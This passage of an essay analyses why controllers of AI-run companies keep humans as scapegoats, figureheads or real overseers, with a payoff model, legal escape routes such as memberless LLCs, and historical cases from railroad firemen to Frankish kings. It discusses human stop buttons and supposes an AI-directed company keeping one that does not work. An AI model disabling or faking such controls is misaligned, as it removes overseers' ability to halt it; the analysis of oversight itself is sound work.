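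The person who takes the blame needs enough visible control to make the blame believable. According to Crootof and colleagues, a human with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision might fairly be held responsible. A controller who wants a scapegoat only needs the public to assume that the human had all four. A job title and an override button may be enough. Giving the human real authority would add a risk for the controller, because the human might use it.

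Operators don't always get blamed when a machine fails. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, but the technicians who ran it did not take the blame. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had had months to trace the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. Good technical investigation can therefore make a human useless as a scapegoat, especially if the findings come out before the public has decided whom to blame.

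A shortage of volunteers could also lead controllers to stop keeping a human to take the blame for accidents. Anyone who understands the job will want high pay, insurance or some real control over the system, and at some point the controller would do better to pay for the accidents itself. That point depends heavily on liability law, which can make having someone to blame valuable or worthless.

### Customers who want a person

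Some customers prefer to be served by people. This differs from legitimacy because the customer isn't accepting anyone's authority. A person who pays extra for a human yoga teacher is buying human company along with the exercise.

The preference depends on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2018 American experiment in which people judged human and algorithmic decisions about equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling shifts. For tasks such as hiring and evaluating workers, they judged algorithmic decisions less fair and felt worse about them.

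The preference for humans has limits even in nursing, where a human touch ought to matter. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* covers an experiment with 1,502 American adults. They trusted human nurses more, but how intuitive the advice was mattered most. A hospital whose AI gives sensible-sounding advice might lose less trust than it expects by removing the nurse.

How much authority this human needs depends on what the customer came for. A waiter can be excellent without any say in how the restaurant runs. A complaints agent who can only read out the software's decision will quickly disappoint customers, because they wanted someone who could make an exception. The controller might let the agent approve small refunds, which is real authority over a very small part of the business.

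The role ends when too few customers will pay for it, and surveys are a poor guide to whether they will. In a study by Wang and colleagues, job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. They would apply despite some disapproval, probably because they needed a job. People may also choose machines and then like the results less. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* reports on an experiment in which people preferred to have AI redistribute earnings between players but were happier with decisions made by humans. A business that followed such preferences would remove the human and leave its customers less satisfied.

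### Banks, courts and counterparties

A company run by AI still has to deal with organisations that expect a human. A bank wants to know who is opening the account, and a landlord may want a personal guarantee. In court, somebody has to swear that the company's documents are genuine. Having a person who can meet these demands gives the company access to money, property and legal remedies. This is close to what Crootof and colleagues call the interface role.

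For most of this, the human needs authority only on paper. The bank cares that the signature binds the company, and an AI system can decide what the person signs. Authority on paper is less likely to be enough in negotiations and trials. A supplier may refuse to bargain with someone who has to check every concession with a machine, and a good lawyer will soon expose a witness who doesn't know how the company made its decisions.

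Controllers may keep a human because the parties they deal with insist on one. This reason overlaps with legal requirements, because those parties may insist only to comply with a rule that applies to them. From 2018, for example, American rules required banks to identify an individual with significant responsibility for managing a company that opened an account. The rule applied to the bank, but it gave the company a reason to have such a person. If regulators dropped a rule like that, banks might stop asking, and the company could lose its reason for keeping the human even if its own legal obligations stayed the same.

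When no rule requires a human, the role lasts as long as the people on the other side want to deal with one. Two companies that both negotiate through AI have little reason to send people to meet each other. One of them might keep a human negotiator for partners who still prefer to deal with a person, but that negotiator becomes less valuable each time a partner automates.

### Someone to stop the machine

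A controller who doesn't fully trust its AI has a reason to keep a human with real power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this case in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026). He notes that engineers can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to a particular piece of code but can't trace an AI model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. Companies nevertheless give these models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He argues that a supplier's assurances don't relieve the company of responsibility.

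Nadella proposes treating a model like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control. Companies already restrict such employees' access and log their actions. He wants similar controls for AI, kept outside the model so that it can't tamper with them. He also wants an authorised person to "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task".

Nadella recommends using models to test one another, but warns that a company could end up with one opaque model watching another inside an opaque system. A human is useful as a check because, though slower and less knowledgeable, they won't usually fail in the same way and at the same time as the software. Nadella gives no data on how often a human who can stop the system prevents harm, and his company, Microsoft, has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they can use AI safely. The argument is still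 sound for any owner who could lose a lot from one bad action.

A token role won't do, because the person has to be able to stop the model. But that power is narrow. A night-shift engineer could hold it without any say in the company's strategy, and the directors could remain figureheads. The power also weakens if stopping is too expensive, as it was for the boards in the 80,000 Hours scenario. Another of Nadella's principles, that no important outcome should depend on a single model, helps with this. If a second model can take over the work, the engineer can stop the first one without shutting down the business.

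A controller can't easily use the same person as both a brake and a scapegoat. To act as a brake, the engineer needs good information and enough time to act, but a scapegoat is most useful when they lack both and the public doesn't know. Nadella also wants every meaningful action by a model to leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read. Such records would help the engineer and, after an accident, show how many seconds the engineer had to react.

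The owners would lose their reason to pay for the engineer if automated safeguards became clearly more reliable, or if the AI worked so fast that a human could only stop it after the damage was done. Human owners want someone who can stop the AI because they may lose control of it. An AI system that already directs the company might want protection against its own mistakes, but it could get that from another AI. If it kept the engineer mainly to reassure investors, it wouldn't need to provide a working stop button.

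## Which kind of retention survives competition?

Competition usually threatens a human's authority before it threatens their position. Keeping someone who only signs off on the AI's decisions adds a salary and a little delay, but someone who can overrule the AI may do so wrongly, and those mistakes become more damaging as the AI improves. A controller may therefore keep the signer voluntarily, but give a human real authority only if the law requires it or if the controller fears something that only a human with authority can prevent.

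A small model can show how these costs compare with legal penalties. The model and all its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of these quantities.

### Three options for the controller

Suppose the law says that a human must genuinely review a company's decisions. The controller can obey and give a human real authority, keep a human in a *token role*, or keep no human at all. A person in a token role satisfies the wording of a rule, or an audience, but decides nothing. The baseline, set at zero, is running the AI alone in a world without the law.

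A human with real authority is worth u to the controller and costs c, so the payoff is u − c. A human in a token role is worth v and costs t, but the regulator detects the token role with probability q and imposes a penalty G, so the payoff is v − t − qG. If the controller keeps nobody, the regulator detects this with probability p and imposes a penalty F, so the payoff is −pF.

Let u = 2, v = 1.5, c = 10, t = 1, F = 100 and G = 40. The two humans are almost equally useful because an audience often can't tell them apart or doesn't mind the difference, as the court experiments by Chen and colleagues suggested. Their costs differ widely because only one of them can slow the company down or change its decisions.

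| Situation | Real authority (u − c) | Token role (v − t − qG) | No human (−pF) | Best for the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enforcement (p = 0.2, q = 0.25) | −8 | −9.5 | −20 | Real authority |
| Enforcement ten times weaker (p = 0.02, q = 0.025) | −8 | −0.5 | −2 | Token role |
| No enforcement | −8 | 0.5 | 0 | Token role |
| No enforcement, and v falls to 0.8 | −8 | −0.2 | 0 | No human |

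The human loses their authority in the second row but keeps their position until the fourth. In the third row, the law no longer matters. Only interest-driven retention keeps them in the position, because the figurehead is worth slightly more than they cost.

If p and q fall together, the controller moves from the first row to the second, a token role, once enforcement has weakened by 15%, which a hiring freeze at the regulator might be enough to cause. But even with v at 0.8, where the token human isn't worth their cost, the law keeps somebody in the seat until enforcement has weakened by 98%.

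Competition also puts much more pressure on companies to drop human authority than to drop figureheads. Without enforcement, a company that gives a human real authority loses 8 a year compared with running the AI alone, while one that keeps a slightly unprofitable figurehead loses 0.2. The second company could keep its figurehead for decades out of habit, especially if it has few competitors.

The order holds only if a token role is easier to get away with than an empty seat. Suppose the legislature raises G to 100, so that a faked review carries the same penalty as a missing one, and enforcement then falls to 30% of its original strength. Real authority still yields −8, a token role yields −7 and an empty seat yields −6, so the controller would go straight from a human with authority to no human. This is worse for the human but more honest, because outsiders can see that the seat is empty.

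In practice, a token role is probably easier to hide. Anyone can check whether a company has registered a director, but finding out whether a reviewer really decides means studying how they work. The example therefore favors the law by setting q higher than p. If q were 0.2 instead of 0.25, the token role would be the better option even in the first row, at −7.5 against −8. Research on human reviewers gives more reason to expect token review. Both probabilities could rise or fall once regulators use AI too.

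Some laws require only that a human hold the seat. They don't punish token roles, so q is zero, and the token role beats real authority however carefully the regulator checks for empty seats. Delaware's requirement that directors be natural persons comes close to this, although directors also owe general duties.

### When the human makes worse decisions

Real authority might be so expensive because the losses from bad human decisions grow as the AI improves. Salaries and delays are also part of c, but they needn't grow. A human who overrules a mediocre system will often be right, but once the system is excellent, overruling it will usually replace a good decision with a worse one.

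Medicine has some of the clearest figures. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a test of their diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The system asks about a patient's history, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results arrive, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

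Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients like those in the hard cases, and the AI diagnoses 830 correctly and 170 incorrectly. If a doctor who can overrule the AI wrongly rejects one in ten of its correct diagnoses, 83 patients lose the right diagnosis. The doctor must then correct 83 of the AI's 170 mistakes, nearly half, just to match the accuracy of the AI alone. A doctor who solves about a third of such cases unaided probably can't do that, unless the AI tends to fail on cases that doctors find easy. If the doctor can't, the hospital would get more accurate diagnoses by having the doctor approve every AI diagnosis.

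The one-in-ten figure is invented. To estimate c, a hospital would most need to know how well a doctor would choose when to overrule the system, and the published scores don't measure that because the system and the physicians worked separately.

The test has other limits. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a real hospital could send a baffling patient to a team of specialists. The hard cases were highly unusual, and most patients have ordinary complaints. All the cases were simulated, so the scores don't measure whether patients would get better treatment or live longer. Microsoft plans to test the system on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

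In 2025, Microsoft's researchers reported 85.5% accuracy for the system and 20% for 21 physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians hadn't been allowed textbooks or help from colleagues, which are a normal part of medical practice. Microsoft's researchers at least partly dealt with this objection in the 2026 study, where access to references raised the physicians' score on the hard cases from 22% to 36%. This closed less than a quarter of the gap with the system, though the physicians still couldn't consult colleagues.

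Results from other studies are mixed. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in which o1, an older OpenAI model, outperformed physicians on diagnostic tasks that included real emergency cases. But HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers a study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible diagnoses. A doctor might earn their authority by noticing a diagnosis the AI had not considered. Where people still improve the results, as the reviewers of Michigan's fraud accusations did, c may be lower than u, in which case the controller has a reason to want some real review even if no law requires it.

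The controller's costs also differ from the harm that bad decisions cause. A missed diagnosis hurts the patient first, and the hospital loses money only if the patient sues, leaves or warns others. A trading firm can see the cost of a bad override in its accounts the same day. Competition should therefore remove human authority faster in trading than in medicine, even if human mistakes do more harm in medicine.

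### One rule for every rival

The best argument for mandates is that they can bind every competitor at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI, possibly until they can't compete at all. Without a law, an insurer in the model that gives its reviewers real authority gets −8 a year, while a rival with token reviewers gets 0.5. The first insurer will eventually have to copy its rival or go out of business, even if its managers and customers would prefer real review.

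Suppose a law forces all insurers to give reviewers real authority. Each insurer gets −8, so none loses ground to the others by complying, and they can probably pass much of the cost on to the public through higher premiums. Voluntary retention can't achieve this, because each insurer would gain by being the only one to drop its reviewers. A mandate can therefore preserve something that every company would be willing to keep if the others did too.

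This argument seems right to the extent that the regulator catches cheats. A weakly enforced law does almost nothing for the companies that obey it, even if it applies equally to everyone on paper. With enforcement ten times weaker, an honest insurer gets −8 and a cheating rival gets −0.5, which leaves the honest insurer 7.5 behind, compared with 8.5 if there were no law at all.

Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight as one way to limit AI's influence, but they expect such measures to "serve mostly as stopgaps". They worry mainly that the more value a rule sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading it. The model gives the same result. With the other numbers unchanged, the controller prefers real authority to a token role only if the expected penalty, qG, is greater than c − 1.5. At c = 10, the threshold is 8.5, so the example's expected penalty of 10 is enough. If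 better AI raises c to 30, the threshold rises to 28.5, and the regulator would have to catch 71% of token roles instead of 25%, or nearly triple the penalty.

Few laws adjust this way. California's SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation no matter how much the software improves, so the law could become ineffective even if no one repeals or amends it.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries. A country that gives up some of the economic benefits of AI to preserve human influence could fall behind one that doesn't, and the countries with the most powerful economies might then be those whose people have the least power. Countries would need to coordinate their mandates to prevent this. The paper cites MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

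That may be too pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much human oversight would cost or how quickly countries would abandon it. Rich countries have had expensive rules on wages, safety and pollution for decades while trading with countries that have weaker ones. Governments can also apply a rule based on where the customer is. Georgia's requirement that a licensed provider approve AI refusals protects patients in Georgia, so to avoid it an insurer would presumably have to give up its customers there, not just move its headquarters.

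This works less well for exporters. A factory whose managers can overrule its AI has to compete with foreign factories whose managers can't, and its own government can't regulate those factories. Armies have the same problem, with more dangerous consequences. The comparison with labour and safety rules would also fail if AI became far more competent than people, since a country can tolerate a 2% loss of productivity much more easily than a 50% loss. Still, these measures can last a long time even as a stopgap, and Kulveit and colleagues think they may be important steps towards something more robust.

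### Changing the legal form

A company may be able to escape a rule about directors without breaking it, by becoming a kind of company that has no directors. The American limited liability company, or LLC, is one possibility. It runs under a private contract called an operating agreement, and its owners are known as members. The law professor Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that software could operate through an LLC with no members at all. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure:

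1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement that commits it to act as a particular software system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the system needs.
4. The founder leaves.

If this works, the software can own property, sign contracts and sue through the LLC, and no human inside the company can overrule it.

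Matt Scherer, a lawyer, objects to the fourth step, arguing that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue after its only member had left, because that would defeat the purpose of the statutes. Bayern replies that the founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would still have a member, as the law may require, but no human members. In a short post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) also imagines an LLC with thousands of human members who would be figureheads because they could act only unanimously, if at all.

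Even if Scherer is right about most courts, companies without members could still be viable in practice if one state's courts accepted them. American states generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so the other states would probably recognise these companies too.

Most owners wouldn't want to take the fourth step, because it means giving their company away. But they could stop after the second or third step, keep the profits, and let software manage the LLC without a human board. A small business could do this fairly easily, but a large listed company would find it harder, since LLCs are much less common than corporations on public stock markets.

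Changing its legal form lets a company escape only the rules about its own structure. Bayern accepts that a memberless LLC would still face outside regulation, that the state could sue to dissolve it, and that legislatures could repeal the statutes that allow it. A clinic run by software would still need licensed staff for any work the law reserves for them. Rules about particular decisions should therefore be harder to escape than rules about who sits on the board.

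### Moving the company

The owners could also register the company somewhere else. American states earn fees from registering companies, which gives them a reason to offer attractive company law. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argues that this competition would make it virtually impossible for any government to stop software from controlling companies. If one state banned this control, the companies could quickly move to another. On this view, companies that can choose their regulator will choose the one that regulates least, and the competition ends in "no meaningful regulation at all".

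LoPucki adds that governments, particularly in the United States, often can't tell who controls the companies they register. A regulator can't enforce a requirement for a human controller without knowing who controls the company. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to make ownership more visible, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners.

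Other scholars think better of competition between states, or doubt that there is much of it. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, called it the "genius of American corporate law", because states that want companies' fees have to respond to investors' concerns. If investors want human directors, competition could protect the legal requirement for them. Jonathan Macey described the competition as highly imperfect, because Delaware dominates it. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued that a company's legal home affects only disputes between its directors and shareholders. LoPucki's answer, which is convincing on the question of human directors, is that company law also determines who can control a company and what the government knows about them.

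Delaware is the best evidence against LoPucki's argument. It has won this competition for decades, and it still requires every director of a corporation to be human. If competition removed every restriction, this one should have gone long ago. But while no software could do a director's job, companies had no reason to lobby against the rule or leave. A better test will come when large companies want software on their boards and another state offers to allow it.

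### When each kind lasts longer

Human roles kept because they are useful last longer than roles kept by law when the law is weak or easy to avoid and somebody still values the human's presence. A private bank whose rich clients insist on meeting a person will employ one whatever the bank's legal form, at least until a new generation of clients prefers to talk to software.

When the public doesn't see a role, a legal mandate keeps people in it longer than their value to the employer would. Customers rarely meet the reviewer who approves an insurer's refusals, so the reviewer's value as a figurehead, v, may be almost zero. If v is only 0.1, the insurer drops the reviewer immediately without enforcement, but with the law it keeps somebody in the role until enforcement has fallen by about 91%. The reviewer's job is safest if the insurer can't serve its customers from somewhere the law doesn't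 apply and the regulator can easily tell when the role is empty.

Keeping the reviewer's authority is harder. Without a law, the controller gives a human real authority only if the extra usefulness, u − v, is greater than the extra cost, c − t. In the example, the extra usefulness is 0.5 and the extra cost is 9, so only a well-enforced mandate preserves the human's authority. That mandate has to become stricter as the AI improves.

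The exception is a human who can prevent a disaster, like the engineer in Nadella's argument who can stop a model mid-task. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost it 2,000, and the engineer would prevent it. The engineer's authority is then worth 20 a year, while a token engineer who can't stop the model would save the company nothing. The power to stop the system also costs less than a say in every decision, because the engineer seldom uses it. A sensible controller would give the engineer a working stop button even if no law required one.

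That controller can still lose out to competitors. A rival that saves money by dropping its engineer has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an accident. Meanwhile, it can charge lower prices, and its managers will look more efficient to investors. Most of the careless companies could therefore be ahead of the careful one when the first accident happens, and the careful one may already have closed or dismissed its engineer. A well-enforced law requiring every company to keep an engineer with a working stop button would remove the careless companies' advantage.

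## What happened to offices kept after their work was gone?

Law and usefulness have each kept people in office long after their work disappeared or passed to somebody else. American railroads employed firemen on diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend, for about half a century because union agreements and state laws required it. Japanese shoguns kept emperors for nearly seven centuries because an emperor's appointment made a warlord's rule look lawful. The firemen's jobs disappeared gradually, mostly on terms that protected or paid off the men who held them. Useful figureheads could lose their positions for other reasons, such as when the ruler found another source of authority or a rival overthrew the ruler.

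### Firemen without a fire

On a steam locomotive the fireman fed the fire and, when he had time, watched the track and signals. Railroads were running some electric locomotives without firemen as early as 1910, and some diesel yard engines without them in the 1920s, according to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), a panel President Reagan appointed to investigate a railroad labour dispute. When fast diesel passenger trains arrived in the mid-1930s, some companies planned to run them with only an engineer.

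In February 1937, while diesels were still rare, the firemen's union signed the National Diesel Agreement with most of the country's railroads. The railroads promised to put a fireman on main-line diesel passenger trains and on almost every other diesel except light yard engines. They then counted 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives among them, and six of the nine railroads on their negotiating committee didn't own a diesel. Emergency Board No. 70's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1949) records the union president's estimate that the agreement would mean hiring about 230 men immediately. He told local leaders that the future jobs mattered more. By 1960 diesels had replaced steam, and the railroads had promised a fireman for nearly all of them.

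The promise cost the railroads little when they made it, but it automatically applied to every diesel they bought afterwards. The fixed penalty in California's SB 947 doesn't grow with the technology.

Diesel firemen still did some work. They kept a lookout, checked the engines and could take over if the engineer collapsed. Union witnesses in 1949 said firemen spent about 30% of running time in the engine room, while the railroads' witnesses gave a substantially lower figure. The union wanted a second fireman on large diesels, and in 1950 it struck selected railroads for six days to get one. The agreement that followed required a fireman on all locomotives, with four narrow exceptions.

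The railroads paid for all this, and the union was the main enforcer. It was probably a better enforcer than most regulators, because its members would notice a missing fireman, their wages depended on the rule, and they could strike.

### The award of 1963

The railroads first made a concerted effort to drop firemen from freight and yard diesels in 1956, and failed. A presidential commission then studied railroad work rules for more than 13 months, held 96 days of hearings, and concluded in February 1962 that thousands of firemen were "not essential to the safety or efficiency of railroad operations". Negotiations failed again. In August 1963, with a national strike looming, Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration, which Time magazine said it had never before imposed in peacetime. Time reported that the arbitration board found almost all of the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard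 diesels "not necessary".

Under the award, each railroad listed the crews it thought could work without a fireman. The local union chairman could then keep firemen on up to a tenth of those crews, and nobody could challenge his choices. What happened to the other firemen depended mainly on how long they had worked.

| Length of service | Terms for a regular fireman |
|---|---|
| Two years or less | Dismissal with severance pay |
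| Two to ten years | The railroad could offer a comparable job, with a five-year guarantee, and dismiss him with severance pay if he refused |
| More than ten years | He kept his position until he died, retired, resigned or gave cause for dismissal |

While the award was in force, the railroads cut about 18,000 firemen and paid roughly $36 million in severance, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Bangor and Aroostock R. Co. v. Brotherhood of Loc. F. & E* (1966). That is about $2,000 per job cut. Only about 1,200 firemen accepted other positions under the award.

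The arbitrators found no evidence that firemen were "being paid to do nothing", and they thought some runs needed one for safety. The diesel fireman's role was therefore not quite a token one, which makes the case a weaker test of what a rule can preserve. He also had no authority to lose, so the case is better evidence about keeping a position than about keeping control.

### When the award ran out

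The award expired for the firemen at the end of March 1966. The union argued that the old agreement applied in full again, so the railroads had to refill the positions. The District Court held that the jobs were permanently abolished.

An appeals court changed part of this in 1967. Judge Leventhal (1971), in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe*, explained that Congress hadn't specified what would happen after the award, so a general labour statute, the Railway Labor Act, governed the matter. Under that act, existing work rules stay in force until the two sides change them through a set procedure. Crews that had lost their fireman under the award could therefore go on without one, but crews that still had a fireman on the award's last day had to keep the position even after the man died or retired. Any new run needed a fireman because it came under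 the 1950 agreement. The judges admitted that this might mean going back to an era that official experts considered "technologically outdated".

The two sides then disputed the meaning of "new". The railroads filed a 50-page motion with a 60-page affidavit and about 107 pages of exhibits, and the union's reply had 280 pages of appendices. The railroads wanted to start runs without firemen as long as the total number of crews in a district stayed within its earlier maximum. Leventhal rejected this in 1971. But a harvest train that ran without a fireman in August 1965 and stopped for the winter did not count as new when it resumed the following summer.

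By 1970 the dispute over railway firemen was the country's longest-running labour dispute, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970). A 1972 agreement ended the requirement for firemen on particular freight and yard runs and made the job a training post for future engineers. The job had lost its original purpose, but its new training role gave the union a reason to defend it. About 5,000 of the jobs remained when the Los Angeles Times reported on the dispute in September 1985, and a union spokesman argued that they should continue because engineers were drawn from the firemen.

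Emergency Board No. 208 concluded that the firemen's duties had disappeared by 1960 and recommended not refilling positions as people left them. The union and the railroads adopted that approach in a national agreement in October 1985, 22 years after the arbitrators' verdict.

### Firemen at the state line

Many states also had "full-crew" laws, which set a minimum number of workers for a train. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that the federal award didn't override these laws, so a railroad that the award allowed to drop firemen could still have to carry one in Arkansas.

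In November 1964, 61% of California's voters approved Proposition 17, which repealed the state's crew requirements and put the award into effect there, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 17, Railroad Labor Initiative (1964)*. The text is still in force as section 6900.5 of the California Labor Code, which declares that "featherbedding", the employment of unnecessary workers, should end on the railroads. Ballotpedia also records that about 53% of Arizona's voters approved a similar measure that year.

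Other states kept their laws for longer. Time reported that freight trains stopped at the Arkansas border to pick up one or two extra men and dropped them off on the way out. Until February 1968, one railroad that ran from Ohio into Michigan carried firemen just over the state line to comply with Ohio's law, according to a judgment by Judge Young. Their assigned runs were about two miles long. In *The march to one-person crews continue …*, Keppen recalls from his early career as a railroad worker that firemen on trains leaving Wisconsin stayed aboard into Minnesota and Illinois, which didn't require them.

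Arkansas passed its two laws in 1907 and 1913, when most locomotives burned coal. A group of railroads challenged them in the 1960s, and a federal trial court agreed that the extra men had "no substantial effect on safety". The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 1968. Justice Black wrote that the evidence conflicted and that the choice between cost and safety belonged to legislators. He noted that accidents rose between 1964 and 1966 while crews shrank, although the trial court had observed that the rise began earlier. The railroads claimed that the unnecessary men earned $7.6 million a year, but admitted that the net cost was lower because engineers who worked without a fireman got extra pay.

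Most of the people who could repeal Arkansas's full-crew laws didn't pay for them directly. The laws exempted all 17 railroads that operated only within the state, and the 1907 law covered 10 of the 11 that crossed its borders. Repeal was rejected by 55.5% of voters in 1958 (Ballotpedia, *Arkansas Repeal of Full Crew Laws, Initiative 1 (1958)*) and by 54.1% in 1970 (Ballotpedia). In 1972, 62.7% voted for it (Ballotpedia, *Arkansas Full Railroad Crew Laws, Initiated Act 1 (1972)*). The 1972 measure protected current employees from losing their jobs or earnings, which probably won over some opponents. The national agreement reached a few months before the vote may also have contributed to the swing of nearly 17 points.

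New York's legislature repealed two of its three full-crew laws in 1966 but deliberately kept the one that required a fireman. Ten railroads had sued over the state's laws in 1961. *New York Central Railroad v. Lefkowitz* (Bergan, 1968) describes a trial that lasted almost four months and had 110 witnesses. The railroads lost, and the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed their appeal the next year. In Alaska, the legislature's *An Act Relating to safety practices by railroad companies* (1970) newly required a fireman or helper on passenger trains "regardless of the form of energy used for propulsion". Legislators didn't repeal it until 1983.

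Repealing a full-crew law didn't always let railroads drop firemen, because another rule could still require them. In *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company* (1969), the D.C. Circuit restated an earlier holding that if a state repealed its full-crew law after the award had expired, railroads could no longer use the award to drop the firemen the law had protected. The repeal test from earlier in this comparison therefore has to remove every rule that requires the human, including private agreements.

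The argument has since moved to other crew members. At least 13 states had laws on train crew size in 2020, and seven of them required at least two people (Connecticut General Assembly, 2020). New York passed a law requiring two-person crews in December 2023, according to the rail union SMART-TD.

### A king without powers

Sweden's 1974 constitution, in force since January 1975, kept the monarchy but removed its powers. The previous constitution, from 1809, gave the king alone the power to govern, but since 1917 kings had accepted governments that parliament supported. For nearly sixty years, then, the king had legal powers that he didn't use. Today the speaker of parliament proposes a prime minister, parliament votes on the proposal, and the government issues new laws without a royal signature. The monarch is still head of state, opens the parliamentary year and chairs an advisory council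 on foreign affairs. Taxpayers fund the office through an annual grant.

Bagehot would have called Sweden's monarchy a purely dignified office. The programme of the Social Democrats, then in government, called for a republic, but in 1971 the main parties agreed to keep the monarchy with only ceremonial duties. Abolishing it would now take two votes in parliament with an election between them.

Formal powers can matter even if a figurehead seldom uses them. In February 1914 King Gustaf V told thousands of farmers outside the palace that he wanted stronger defences than his government had proposed, and the government resigned. Swedish monarchs no longer have a constitutional role in choosing the next government, which makes the office much safer for politicians to keep.

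Sweden's monarchy has lasted more than half a century in this form, but the constitutional rule protecting it may not be the main reason. Polls have usually found that more Swedes want to keep the monarchy than abolish it, so politicians might well keep it even without that rule. An office that can't overrule anyone is also little burden on the government, which fits the payoff model's prediction that figureheads outlast human authority.

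### Borrowed authority

Rulers who chose to keep figureheads usually had an army but a weak claim to the throne. In Japan, the imperial court gave the warlord Minamoto no Yoritomo the title of shogun in 1192. Military rulers then governed in the emperor's name until the 1860s, except for a short interruption in the 1330s and some decades of civil war when no shogun had much power. Because the emperor appointed the shogun, even a very powerful shogun had a reason to keep the court going.

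The emperors depended on the military rulers for money and suffered when those rulers were weak. Go-Kashiwabara became emperor in 1500, but the court couldn't afford his enthronement ceremony until 1521. The Tokugawa family, who became shoguns in 1603, gave the court more land and a steadier income. They also stationed an official in Kyoto to watch the court, and in 1615 they issued a code that directed the emperor towards scholarship and the arts.

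Someone who ruled on behalf of a figurehead could become a figurehead too. In Japan, for much of the thirteenth century, regents from the Hōjō family made the decisions for shoguns who officially governed for the emperor.

The Frankish kingdom, which covered much of modern France and western Germany, had a similar arrangement. Its kings came from the Merovingian family, but by the late seventh century the real ruler was usually the mayor of the palace, originally the head of the royal household. Einhard, a courtier of Charlemagne, described a long-haired king who sat on the throne, gave ambassadors the answers he had been taught, and lived on one modest estate and an allowance from the mayor. Charlemagne's family had deposed the Merovingians, so Einhard had good reason to make them look useless. Legal records suggest that some late kings had more influence than he admitted, since a few of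 their judgments went against the mayor's family.

When King Theuderic IV died in 737, Charles Martel, the mayor of the palace, left the throne empty until his own death in 741. Frankish custom favoured a Merovingian king, but evidently nobody could force Charles to appoint one. His sons faced revolts and needed support, so in 743 they put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne. This is one of the closest historical examples of rulers doing away with a figurehead, finding that they needed one, and bringing one back.

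The Mamluks, soldiers of mostly slave origin who ruled Egypt and Syria, also needed a respectable source of authority. In 1258 the Mongols killed the caliph in Baghdad, the head of the Abbasid dynasty and in theory the leader of the Muslim community. Baybars became sultan in Cairo in 1260 after helping to murder his predecessor. The next year he welcomed a refugee who claimed to be an Abbasid, recognised him as caliph, and received from him a formal grant of the right to rule. Later sultans housed and paid a line of caliphs who did the same for them. Foreign rulers, including a sultan of Delhi, also sought recognition from the Cairo caliphs, which added to the Mamluks' prestige.

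### A pope's answer

Grimoald, a Frankish mayor, tried to replace the Merovingians about a century before another mayor succeeded. He put his own son on a throne, but rival nobles overthrew Grimoald and he was put to death. He had power, but his family had no accepted claim to be royal.

Pippin, one of the brothers who had installed Childeric, found a reason to replace him. According to the *Royal Frankish Annals*, he sent envoys to ask Pope Zachary whether it was right that the Franks had kings without power. The pope replied that it was better to give the title to the man who had the power. In 751 the leading Franks made Pippin king, bishops anointed him with holy oil, and Childeric went to a monastery. Pope Stephen II anointed Pippin again in 754, when the papacy badly needed Frankish help against the Lombards in Italy.

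The historian Rosamond McKitterick has questioned whether Zachary gave this answer, since Pippin's supporters wrote the accounts. Even if they invented it, they apparently thought the church's approval would persuade people that a king no longer had to descend from the old kings. A company could similarly drop its human chair if its lenders came to trust an insurer's guarantee more than a meeting with a person.

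The office of caliph in Cairo lasted 256 years with Mamluk support and ended because the Mamluks lost a war to the Ottomans. The Ottoman sultan Selim I conquered Egypt in 1517 and took the last Cairo caliph, al-Mutawakkil III, to Constantinople. The Ottomans had ruled through their own dynasty for more than two centuries and had little use for a caliph who could approve sultans.

### The emperor changes hands

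A figurehead is useful to whoever controls it because people respect the office, but the controller's enemies can use that respect too. In 1221, the retired emperor Go-Toba called for war against the shogunate, Japan's military government, and was exiled. In 1333, warriors who supported Emperor Go-Daigo destroyed the shogunate at Kamakura, and he tried to rule in person for about three years.

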